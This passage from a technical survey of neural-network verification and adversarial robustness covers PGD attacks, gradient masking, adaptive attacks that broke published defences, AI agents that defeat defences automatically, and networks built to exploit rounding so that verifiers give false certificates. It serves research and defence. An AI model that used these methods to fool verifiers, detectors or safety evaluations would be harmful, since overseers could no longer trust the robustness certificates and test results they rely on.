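Each plane is exact at three corners of the square and far too high at the fourth. At (1, −1), for example, the first plane gives an upper bound of 3, but the true product is −1. Taking the lower of the two planes at each point gives a much better bound, but that bound is no longer flat, and the number of combinations grows exponentially as a verifier carries it through the network.

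Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, applied existing methods for ReLUs to these products. The lower of two values a and b equals a − max(0, a − b), where the max term is a ReLU. They write the two planes in this form and relax the ReLU, which lets them choose a good flat plane for each product. They tested the method on ten models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, including the small language model TinyBERT. Across 1,400 tasks, it usually gave tighter limits than the previous best method but ran more slowly. It can still produce false alarms, because it does not keep splitting the problem until it reaches an exact answer.

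The competition's vision transformers are also small, with two or three layers, and label only about 60% of their test images correctly. The label must stay the same when each colour value in a picture changes by at most 1/255 of its range. α,β-CROWN proved this for 123 of 200 pictures.

A tool called ACT reported all 200 as safe, in about one second each. Many of these answers have no support from any other tool, so they are weak evidence that the problem is solved. The competition scores verdicts and can expose a false claim of safety only if another tool finds a counterexample. The people who proposed these problems had removed pictures for which gradient search found a counterexample, so mistakes would be especially hard to notice. ACT also received penalties for seven answers in another group, and a sampling tool called SobolBox earned points for "safe" verdicts that its own developer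 describes as unsound. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that others can check.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests models as large as GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights and biases. It checks whether the model's preferred next token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly, within a set radius. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 produced some wrong certificates. Raising it to 2 removed all the known errors, but reduced the share of cases certified at a radius of 0.002 from 54% to 40%.

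Tests of the final factor found no errors in 450 combinations of text and radius, drawn from 150 texts on GPT-2 and a smaller model. The factor was chosen because it passed these tests, but passing them is not a proof. The tests looked for errors using random sampling and gradient search, and both can miss a violation.

### Proofs about exact numbers and programs that round

As mentioned earlier, rounding can invalidate a proof about the exact network. One reason is that the order of additions can change a rounded result. With ordinary 32-bit numbers,

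(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

because numbers of this size are stored in steps of 8 and the added 1 disappears. If the computer subtracts first and adds the 1 afterwards, it gets 1. With 64-bit numbers, both orders give 1. A unit that adds up these three numbers thus reveals something about the computer it runs on, and later layers can use that signal to switch the network's behaviour.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit such differences. They distinguish between verifiers that correctly bound the output of the exact mathematical function and verifiers that correctly bound the output of the deployed program. Some verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but this only makes their bounds reliable for the exact function. The deployed program may add numbers in a different order or use a different precision,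 and on some hardware the order can vary from run to run.

Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested was vulnerable to these networks. They proved that interval analysis and its variants, the usual way to guarantee correct bounds for the exact function, do not guarantee correct bounds for the deployed program. They argue that certifying the deployed program is computationally much harder than certifying the exact function. They built their networks as attacks, so the experiments don't show how often the problem affects ordinarily trained networks. The problem matters most when someone else supplies the network, or when a certificate's margin is so small that rounding error could exceed it.

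Rounding also affects the checking of witnesses. Earlier competitions accepted witnesses that missed the stated conditions by a small amount. One tool could therefore prove the original requirement while another found a violation of a slightly relaxed one, and both answers would count as correct. In 2026, the organisers ran every witness in a fixed software environment and required its input to meet the conditions exactly. If its output missed the conditions by up to 0.0001, the tool still received points, but the witness could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to the boundary still depend on the environment.

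### When trying everything is cheap

Trying every input avoids the mismatch between the exact function and the deployed program, because the tester runs the deployed program itself. The results hold as long as the program always gives the same output for the same input. Exhaustive testing is practical when the set of inputs is small and finite, as it is for the single tokens of a language model.

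A model's vocabulary can include tokens that almost never appeared in its training text. Training barely adjusts the numbers that represent these tokens, so the model may behave strangely when one appears. To find them, a tester can ask the model to repeat each token, using the same wording every time, and record the failures. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so testing each one once would take less than a minute at 1,000 runs per second. If the model repeats every token correctly, the scan proves that it handles that request correctly for the whole vocabulary, but not that it handles the same tokens correctly in other texts.

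Someone with access to the model's weights can do less work by testing only the tokens whose weights resemble those of tokens known to be unused. But this doesn't prove that the remaining tokens are safe, because a token that looks normal could still fail.

Scanning all combinations of tokens takes far longer than scanning individual tokens. At the same speed, all pairs would take about a month and all sequences of three about 4,000 years, so searching whole prompts requires other methods.

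## Gradient-based search and how it fails

Verifiers take a long time because they must account for every input in a set. Gradient search only looks for one counterexample, which usually takes a few thousand runs of the network per image, however many linear regions the network has.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for projected gradient descent, or PGD, as the standard form of gradient search. PGD needs a loss, a number that grows as the network gets closer to a wrong answer. The gradient of the loss is a list with one slope per input value, giving how fast the loss rises as that value increases. To look for an adversarial example within an l∞ distance of ε from a normal input v, PGD works as follows:

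1. Start at a random point x in the ball around v.
2. Run the network forwards to get the loss, then work backwards through its layers to get the gradient.
3. Change every input value by a fixed step α, upwards if its slope is positive and downwards if it is negative.
4. Project the result back into the ball, by resetting any value that is now more than ε from its value in v. Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1.
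5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise return to step 2, and after a set number of steps restart from a new random point.

In symbols, one round is

x_new = Proj(x + α · sign(∇L(x)))

For the l2 distance, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α. The method tries to increase the loss, and is called "descent" because it goes down the negative of the loss.

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so a search with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points needs 4,000 passes. The backward pass gives every slope at once, whereas measuring the slopes by nudging one pixel at a time would take 785 forward passes for a 784-pixel image.

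A linear classifier with three pixels shows what one step does. Suppose its score is

2x1 − x2 + 3x3 − 2.3

and the label is "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. The image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) scores 0.3, so it is a cat. We take the negative of the score as the loss, which has slopes −2, 1 and −3. With α = 0.15 and ε = 0.1, and starting from the image itself, the step leads to (0.05, 0.65, 0.75). Projection brings this back to (0.1, 0.6, 0.8), which scores −0.3, so the label is now "dog".

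A linear classifier has the same slopes everywhere, so this one step finds the worst point in the ball. No change within ε can lower the score by more than ε(2 + 1 + 3), or 6ε, so the nearest label change is 0.05 away. A failed search with ε = 0.04 would have proved that the ball was safe. In a ReLU network, the slopes change from one linear region to the next, so this guarantee no longer holds.

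### What a failed search shows

If PGD changes the label, it has found an adversarial example, but one may still exist if it fails. Marro and Lombardi make the same point about every heuristic attack, meaning any attack that isn't guaranteed to find the nearest adversarial example.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly throughout a ball of a given radius around each image. In practice, researchers count the images that the network labels correctly and on which their attack fails. If the attack misses the adversarial examples near an image, that image is wrongly counted as robust, so the published figure is an upper limit on the true one. Similarly, a search for the smallest change that alters the label can overestimate the size of that change but can't underestimate it.

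### Flat regions, long steps and poor starting points

Gradient search can fail even on the two-unit network from the first section, max(0, x − 1) − 2 · max(0, x − 2). The network's output exceeds the limit of 0.9 only between 1.9 and 2.1. A search that starts at x = 0.5 never moves, because both units are off and the slope is 0. A search that starts at 1.5 with a step of 1 jumps over the peak to 2.5, where the slope is negative, and then back to 1.5. It alternates between these two points forever, and the output is 0.5 at both. With a step of 0.5, the same search goes from 1.5 to the peak at 2.

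Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that fixed step sizes also cause problems on real image classifiers. The loss levelled off after a few steps, so the number of steps was a poor measure of a search's strength. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.

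No choice of step size helps on a formula network, which is built so that its largest output shows whether a logical formula is satisfiable. In the network for the single clause (X1 or X2 or X3), an output above 1/6 counts as a violation. The output is −1/6 at the midpoint of the box, and Soltanalian's equations show that it rises by t/3 whether we move a coordinate up or down by t. From the midpoint, the output rises equally steeply towards all eight corners, seven of which make the clause true and one of which, (0, 0, 0), makes it false.

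We can follow the search by hand, using a step of 0.2.

| Start | Route | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.1, 0), (1, 0.1, 0), (1, 0, 0) | 1/3, a violation |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), then no movement | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) | no movement | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), then no movement | 0 |

The output is exactly 0 wherever all three inputs are at most 1/2 and add up to at most 1. This flat region fills about 10% of the box, and every search that starts with all three inputs below 1/2 ends in it. The search that starts at the midpoint fails because three of the four units are exactly at their bend there, and standard software treats the slope of max(0, z) as 0 when z = 0. Only the fourth unit contributes to the computed gradient, and following that gradient lowers all three inputs, towards the one corner that makes the clause false.

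For a single clause, seven out of eight random starts succeed, but the success rate can be far lower for larger formulas. As an earlier section showed, each clause earns a reward of min(L, 1/3), where L is the average value of its literals, minus a penalty for inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. If we move an input by t towards its nearer end, the penalty in every clause containing it shrinks by t/3, while L falls by at most t/3. The output therefore never falls, so the gradient never pushes an input across 1/2. At best, the search reaches the corner nearest to its starting point, so each random restart amounts to guessing an assignment.

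If a formula has 30 variables and only one satisfying assignment, PGD needs about a billion restarts on average, while a good satisfiability solver would normally need less than a second. PGD's failure comes from its search method and isn't evidence that the instance is hard.

Trained networks have behaved much better in experiments. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 collection of small colour photographs. The searches ended at many points far apart from one another, but the final losses were all similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods would not do much better.

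They also acknowledged that an isolated point with a much higher loss could exist. If the starting points that lead to such a point fill a millionth of the ball, 100,000 random starts miss all of them about 90% of the time.

### Masked gradients

A network has masked gradients if its gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that many proposed defences masked gradients, which made gradient-based search fail but left the adversarial examples in place.

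Masking can come from the loss alone. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Suppose the correct label scores 120 and the only other label scores 0. The other label's probability is then about 10^−52, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores it as 0 and the gradient of the loss becomes 0. Dividing both scores by 100 doesn't change the network's predicted labels, but it raises that probability to 0.23 and makes the gradient usable again.

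Croce and Hein observed this on a published CIFAR-10 classifier. Almost all the slopes were 0 and PGD was ineffective until they divided the scores by a constant. They proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. For a correctly labelled image it is

−(highest score − second highest) / (highest score − third highest)

With scores of 120, 0 and −30, this is −0.8, and it stays at −0.8 if we divide all three by 100.

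Other masking comes from parts of the network that have no useful slope. For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Pixel values of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so the slope is 0, although moving the pixel to 0.56 would change the classifier's input. Athalye and colleagues get around this by running the network forwards with the rounding in place, then computing the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. The resulting slopes are slightly wrong, but over many steps they still lead to adversarial examples. The attack was much weaker or useless on the defences they tried when they also left the rounding-like step out of the forward run.

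Some defences transform each input at random before classifying it, so the gradient from one run applies only to that run's transformation. An attacker can average the gradients over many runs, but this multiplies the computation. With 30 runs per step, a search of 100 steps needs 3,000 forward and 3,000 backward passes. A witness is also harder to check, because a randomised network may misclassify the same input on some runs but not others.

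A defence can also clean up an image by passing it through the same computation many times. The slopes of the rounds multiply, so 50 rounds with a slope of 0.5 each give an overall slope of about 10^−15. Athalye and colleagues avoid this problem by searching only among images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the repeated rounds.

A search can fail even with perfect gradients if its loss measures the wrong thing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found this in several published evaluations and called such losses inconsistent. For example, some classifiers have a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attacker must both cause a wrong label and pass the detector, and might maximise the sum of two scores, one for each goal, where a positive score means success. An image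 with scores of 10 and −1 would then rank above one with scores of 2 and 1, even though the detector rejects the first. Maximising the smaller of the two scores would avoid this problem.

Athalye and colleagues list some warning signs of masking:

- One large step succeeds more often than many small ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than attacks that use the weights.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples in a ball where gradient search finds none.
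- Success does not increase with the radius, or stays below 100% when there is no limit on the change.

The last of these is a sign of trouble because an attacker with no limit could replace the image with a picture of something else. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the list does not catch every case. On the formula network with 30 variables, random sampling and PGD both fail, so comparing them would not reveal that a violation exists.

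### Broken defences and adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, whose designers all claimed they could withstand attackers who can see the weights. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six, when used without other defences, and to 55% for the seventh.

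Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking. Developers run PGD during training and teach the network to label the resulting images correctly. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, consistent with their original claims.

One response was to standardise testing so that a defence's inventors could not choose a weak attack, even by accident. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which combines two versions of Auto-PGD, another gradient method and a random search that uses no gradients. They ran it with the same settings on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers.

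The other response was the adaptive attack, which a tester designs for one defence after studying how it works. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost nobody tested defences this way in 2017, but nearly everyone did by 2020. The team took 13 recent defences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and got around every one using known techniques. The original testers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

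That conclusion now looks too strong. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could read a paper about a defence, study its code and produce images that defeat it. It includes 51 implementations of real defences and 24 tidier ones written as teaching exercises. Together, the agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. The best single agent on the real defences, which used Claude Opus 4, broke 30%, compared with 21% for the best agent in a version released a few months earlier (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). These agents are well behind those of late 2026, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now. Some of the defences already had published attacks, but in the earlier version, giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not improve its results much.

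Agents can also improve the search methods. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents experimenting on their own developed gradient-based attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

Attacks have improved faster than defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a decade in which researchers repeatedly proposed defences and others broke them. Adversarial training has held up, but it takes a lot of compute for large models and lowers accuracy on normal images. Defences with proofs typically guarantee robustness only to changes even smaller than those people cannot see.

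Even for image classifiers, testers can't tell how much a standard attack misses. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, note that high robust accuracy may come from a strong network or a weak attack, and AutoAttack gives no way to tell which. They also found that the ranking of networks depends on the perturbation radius. When they varied the radius under the l2 distance, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places.

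Language models are even harder to test. An adversarial image is clearly defined as one with a small change that makes the model mislabel it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that "harmful" text has no such definition and that what an attacker may type has no natural limit. A gradient search therefore has no agreed loss to maximize, and it also has to deal with text changing in whole tokens. Testers often use another language model to judge the answers, but that judge can make mistakes or be fooled. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

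Experiments on language-model defences fit this account. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks, both automated and human, broke 12 well-known defences. Most attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the papers that introduced the defences had reported rates near zero.

### How close gradient search comes to the true distance

On small networks, a complete verifier can measure what gradient search misses. Marro and Lombardi did this for about 2,300 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used three network designs per dataset and trained each design with three methods, one standard and two for robustness. The networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 weights and biases.

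One experiment ran seven attacks on each image, including PGD and plain random noise, and kept the nearest adversarial example found. It then used an exact solver, MIPVerify, to find the true l∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example. The experiment took about 45,000 hours of processor time.

| Attack settings | Average overestimate, MNIST | Average overestimate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4.09% | 2.21% |
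| Faster | 4.65% | 2.04% |

With the strong settings, the error was below 1/255, the smallest possible change to an 8-bit pixel, for 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. The faster settings did almost as well and took about eight hours on one desktop computer. Which attacks were used mattered more than how many, and leaving out random noise and the simplest one-step attack made almost no difference.

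A small error in the distance can still give a wrong answer about a particular ball. If the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 0.098, a 4% overestimate puts it at 0.102, and a test with a radius of 0.1 finds nothing. Marro and Lombardi suggest correcting the overestimates, because a straight line predicted the true distance from the attack's distance almost perfectly. But fitting such a line requires true distances, and nobody can compute enough of them for large networks.

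The averages also exclude the images for which MIPVerify did not reach an exact answer, about 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. Gradient search may do worse on those images, since whatever slows the solver could also create more places for a search to get stuck. It may also do just as well, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

It is therefore an open question whether the errors stay small in large networks, and Marro and Lombardi warn against assuming that they do. Some indirect evidence suggests they do. Scionis and colleagues built their own collections of attacks and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers that they had not used to choose the attacks. They scored each collection by how closely it matched the best result from a large pool of attacks across all radii, with 100% for a perfect match. With 12,000 passes per image, their collections scored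 between 98% and 100% for the l1, l2 and l∞ distances, and AutoAttack scored between 93% and 100%.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the attacks were more varied, because nearly all of them follow gradients and could miss the same violation. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their score is relative to the pool of attacks. A proof that no nearer violation exists would be an independent check, but for large networks, verifiers can often rule out violations only within a distance much smaller than the one gradient search finds.

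The basic gradient search in the 2026 verification competition missed all the planted violations, which is a reason for caution. Marro and Lombardi's networks all came from ordinary or robust training, and none was designed to mask its gradients. A failed search is thus reasonable evidence of robustness for a similarly trained network, especially if several different attacks fail and none of the warning signs appear. It is much weaker evidence when the network comes from someone who may have wanted the search to fail.

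## Why fragile inputs in typical networks are often easy to find

Gradient search usually finds adversarial examples for ordinary networks within a few steps. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the example of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 94.78% of test images correctly, but 0% when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. The hardness theorems are about the most difficult networks anyone can build, so they seem to have little bearing on the networks people use.

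Since 2020, theorists have proved that adversarial examples are easy to find in several kinds of network with random weights, which networks have before training. These theorems are the best support for the objection, but they cover trained networks only in a special case.

### Why a tiny step is enough

Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs, each 1 or −1, and 10,000 weights, each randomly 0.01 or −0.01. The sign of the output gives the label. A sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size because most of the terms cancel, so the output is typically about 100 × 0.01 = 1 in size. Say it is 0.8.

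We now change every input by 0.01, always in the direction that lowers the output. The changes don't cancel this time, so the output falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, to −0.2, and the label changes even though each input moved by only 1%. Random directions would have moved the output by only about 0.01. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi et al., 2015) proves that linear classifiers tolerate more random noise than adversarial change, by a factor proportional to √d for d inputs.

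Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended this calculation to networks with a hidden layer of k units:

f(x) = [a1 · max(0, w1 · x) + ... + ak · max(0, wk · x)] / √k

Each a is randomly 1 or −1. Each w is a list of d random Gaussian weights with variance 1/d, so its Euclidean length is about 1. The input x has length √d, as it does when each value is about 1 in size.

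1. The output is of order 1. Each w · x is typically about 1 in size, so a sum of k such terms with random signs is of order √k, and dividing by √k leaves a typical output of about 0.7.
2. The gradient's length is also of order 1. The gradient is the sum of a · w over the active units, divided by √k. About half the units are active and their weight lists point in unrelated directions, so its length is about 0.7.
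3. The gradient barely changes over a short step. A step of length 1 in a fixed direction changes each w · x by only about 1/√d, so a unit switches only if its sum was already that close to zero. With 10,000 inputs, about 0.3% of the units switch.
4. The network is therefore almost linear along the step, and the output changes sign after a distance of about |f(x)| divided by the gradient's length. This distance is typically about 1, while the input has length √d.

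For a colour image with 150,528 values, √d is about 388, so the step is roughly 0.25% of the input's length. The third point takes more care to prove because the gradient's direction depends on the weights. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bound the change in the gradient for all directions at once.

They also note that the step can follow the sum of all the a · w lists instead of the gradient. This sum does not depend on the input, so the same direction, followed either forwards or backwards, works for most inputs. Anyone with the weights can calculate it by addition. Wurm's worst-case result, by contrast, is about triggers that work on every input.

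### What each theorem assumes

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first of these results, for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that too few units switch off near the input to make the gradient small, so a search that follows it downhill must soon change the output's sign. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the condition that layers must shrink. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, extended the results to some trained networks.

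| Theorem | Network | Width of the layers | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Random weights, fixed depth | Each layer far narrower than the one before | Many small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Random weights, one hidden layer | From about d(log d)² to e^(d^0.24) units | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Random weights, fixed depth | Narrowest at least a certain power of the logarithm of the widest | One step |
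| Wang and colleagues | One hidden layer, weights close to their random start | From d^2.4 to e^(d^0.24) units | One step |

In every case, the search moves the input by about 1/√d of its length, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The theorems hold with high probability for any non-zero input chosen before the random weights are drawn, so they need no assumption about the data. Bubeck and colleagues also cover smooth alternatives to the ReLU, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to more general activation functions.

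The limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random network gives almost the same output for every input, which rules out adversarial examples. For fixed depths, their bound on the size of the step grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Taken literally, some of these conditions hold only for enormous networks. For one hidden layer, the proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the narrowest width is at least the logarithm of the widest, raised to the power 240, which requires widths with more than 700 digits. Wang and colleagues' two limits on width can both hold only above about 3 million inputs, if we ignore unspecified constants.

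Experiments are better evidence about networks of realistic size. Bubeck and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of random network and input at each size. With one hidden layer and more than 50 input dimensions and hidden units, a single step along the gradient changed the output's sign every time. The average step needed stayed about the same length as they added input dimensions, even though the input vectors became longer. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way once they were large enough.

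### Training that barely moves the weights

Wang and colleagues study lazy training, in which every unit's weights end up very close to their random starting values. Theorists are interested in it because they can prove that very wide networks trained this way learn well.

In their version, inputs have length 1 and each unit's list of weights starts with a length of about √d. Training may move each list by at most C/√m, where m is the number of units and C is a constant. Each unit's contribution then changes by at most C/√m before the network adds up the contributions and divides by √m. The output can therefore change by at most

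m · (C/√m) / √m = C

The output thus remains of order 1. The gradient keeps a length of order √d because only about √m of the m units can switch, so a step of length about 1/√d can still change the label. With high probability, this holds simultaneously for every network whose weights are within the allowed distance, however it was trained, so adversarial training cannot make a network robust unless it moves the weights further. Wang and colleagues conclude that at least 90% of inputs have an adversarial example within about 1/√d.

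They tested this on handwritten zeros and ones. Ordinary lazy training gave less than 1% test error, and the change needed to alter a label shrank in proportion to 1/√d, as predicted.

They then trained networks adversarially while limiting how far the weights could move. For images with 784 pixels and perturbations of length 0.2, robust accuracy dropped quickly to zero when the limit was below about 25/√m, where m is the number of units. Just above that threshold, training could produce networks on which PGD never succeeded. With 1,000 units the threshold is 0.79, and each unit's weight vector starts with a length of about 28, so moving each unit's weights by about 3% was enough to leave the range in which attacks always worked. The task was easy, and PGD may have missed adversarial examples, but the result is a strong reason not to extend the theorem to trained networks in general.

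Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, identify settings in which training produces a fragile network with one hidden layer, even though a robust one would fit the same examples. Their proof does not require the weights to stay near their starting values, but it does need training inputs that are nearly at right angles to one another, which limits how many there can be.

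### Geometric explanations for trained networks

Salvatore and colleagues study the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence is high enough. They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in. If λ1, λ2 and so on are the variances along the samples' main directions, this effective dimension is

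(λ1 + λ2 + ...)² / (λ1² + λ2² + ...)

Three variances of 1 give 3, while variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.4. The result for the standard CIFAR-10 classifier was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. For a standard ImageNet classifier, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a "cat" set that extends in almost every direction must pass close to any picture of a dog. Their simplified model treats the set as a randomly placed ellipsoid. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image, because that is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

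Across 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, those with lower effective dimensions had higher robust accuracy, and their class sets were further from random images. Even the most robust classifiers had an effective dimension of about 250. Samples from a few of their lowest-dimensional classes began to look like horses, dogs and deer, but almost all the other samples looked like noise.

The correlation is informative, but the causal claim is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If the network's output varies continuously, the set of images above 90% confidence strictly has all 3,072 dimensions, in both robust and fragile networks. Effective dimension instead measures how the samples are spread, and they start as noise that varies equally in every direction. If a tiny step is enough to reach the set, the samples will still look like that noise and have an effective dimension close to 3,072. A high effective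 dimension may therefore partly result from the short distance it is supposed to explain.

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*. They argue that networks rely on only a small part of the difference between two classes. For example, suppose the inputs (8, 1) and (−2, 1) have the label "plus", and (2, −1) and (−8, −1) have the label "minus". A linear classifier can get all four right by using only the second number. Moving (8, 1) down by slightly more than 1 then changes the classifier's label. A rule that copies the label of the nearest example would keep the same label for any move shorter than 3.16, half the distance to (2, −1).

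Gao and colleagues prove that this gap grows with the number of inputs, d. In their main examples, linear networks that fit randomly generated data exactly tolerate changes of only constant size, while the nearest-example rule tolerates changes of order √d. They also trained linear networks with 12 inputs. On average, an attacker needed 36% of the change needed against the nearest-example rule, close to the predicted 33%. Of the 20 networks that fitted all the data, this average leaves out two whose weights did not point in the predicted direction.

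They report similar agreement for ImageNet classifiers. But their theorem for nonlinear networks derives its factor of √d by treating the gradients as random directions, unrelated to the difference between the classes. It therefore assumes the misalignment without explaining why training would produce it. A shorter version of the work has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026), which fits the evidence better.

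Other researchers emphasise different causes. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) concerns layers in which a few units or directions dominate, so the layer amplifies changes along them. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, Haldar and colleagues (2026) attribute this vulnerability to stopping training too early. They found that training for longer, or with a method that uses the loss's curvature, made networks considerably more robust without any adversarial training. If so, some of the abundance of adversarial examples comes from how people train networks rather than being an unavoidable result of having many inputs.

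### Finding one violation and ruling out all of them

The objection is correct that the first adversarial example in an ordinarily trained network is often easy to find. This is consistent with the hardness theorems, because a search can succeed quickly where violations are plentiful, while in formula networks they can be very rare.

In a random network, even the distance to the nearest violation is easy to estimate. The gradient barely changes near the input, so no other direction can lower the output much faster than the gradient direction does, and a single well-chosen step finds a violation almost as close as the nearest one. This holds with high probability over the random weights, but it doesn't certify a particular network, which could be one of the rare exceptions.

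Robust training removes the violations that are easiest to find. Bubeck and colleagues recall that early adversarial training produced networks that withstood single-step attacks but not multi-step ones, and that training against multi-step attacks then helped against those too. One of the robust classifiers in Salvatore and colleagues' study keeps 71% accuracy under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 8/255. Gradient search easily beats a standard classifier, but that doesn't help determine whether AutoAttack missed any adversarial examples near those 71% of the test images.

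A worst-case theorem could matter in practice here, but it doesn't show that these images are hard cases either. A theorem showing that typical trained networks are hard to check would have to be about the networks that training produces, given a source of data, an architecture, a training method and random starting weights. It would also need a perturbation radius at which many of the cases contain a violation and many don't, because otherwise a program could nearly always be right by giving the same answer every time. Finally, it would have to show that every fast method fails on a substantial share of these cases, which would probably require an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP.

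Existing hardness proofs, including Soltanalian's theorem about random noise, don't meet the first condition. Cryptographic constructions do give average-case hardness, but only for networks designed to hide a weakness.

Proving that typical trained networks are easy to check would require a fast method that returns either a witness or a certificate for most of them. The results on random and lazily trained networks show how to find witnesses at a distance where almost every input has one. For robustly trained networks, at distances where the best attacks fail on most images, nobody has proved that checking is typically easy or typically hard.

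## Random sampling and regions of small volume

Sampling is the simplest way to look for fragile inputs. It needs neither gradients nor the network's weights, and the expected number of draws to find a fragile input depends only on the hit probability p, the chance that one draw lands in the fragile region.

### The rule of three

If each draw has probability p of landing in the region, the chance that N independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5% when N is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. In the two-unit network from the first section, p is 5%, so 59 draws give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. In the satisfiable eight-clause formula network, the region fills less than 0.005% of the box, so the same chance takes more than 60,000 draws.

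If N draws produce no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the probability p of a failure on any one draw is below about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a million draws without a failure, the bound is three in a million, however large the network is. If a camera system processes 30 images a second and its images resemble the draws, a failure rate at that bound would still produce a failure about every three hours. The bound never reaches zero, so failure-free draws cannot certify that a region is free of failures.

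### Why random directions miss nearby failures

In high dimensions, p can be extremely small even when a failure is close. Suppose the l2 perturbation ball has radius ε and the decision boundary is a flat surface ε/2 from its centre. A change of length ε in a random direction crosses the boundary only if its component toward the boundary is at least ε/2.

A direction in d dimensions is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1, so each number is typically about 1/√d in size. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and 1/√d is about 0.018. Crossing the boundary requires one particular number to be at least 0.5, almost 28 times its typical size. The probability is at most

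exp(−d/8)

which is about 10^−167. One gradient step always succeeds here, because the gradient is perpendicular to a flat boundary. For 1% of random directions to cross, the boundary would have to be within about 4% of the radius.

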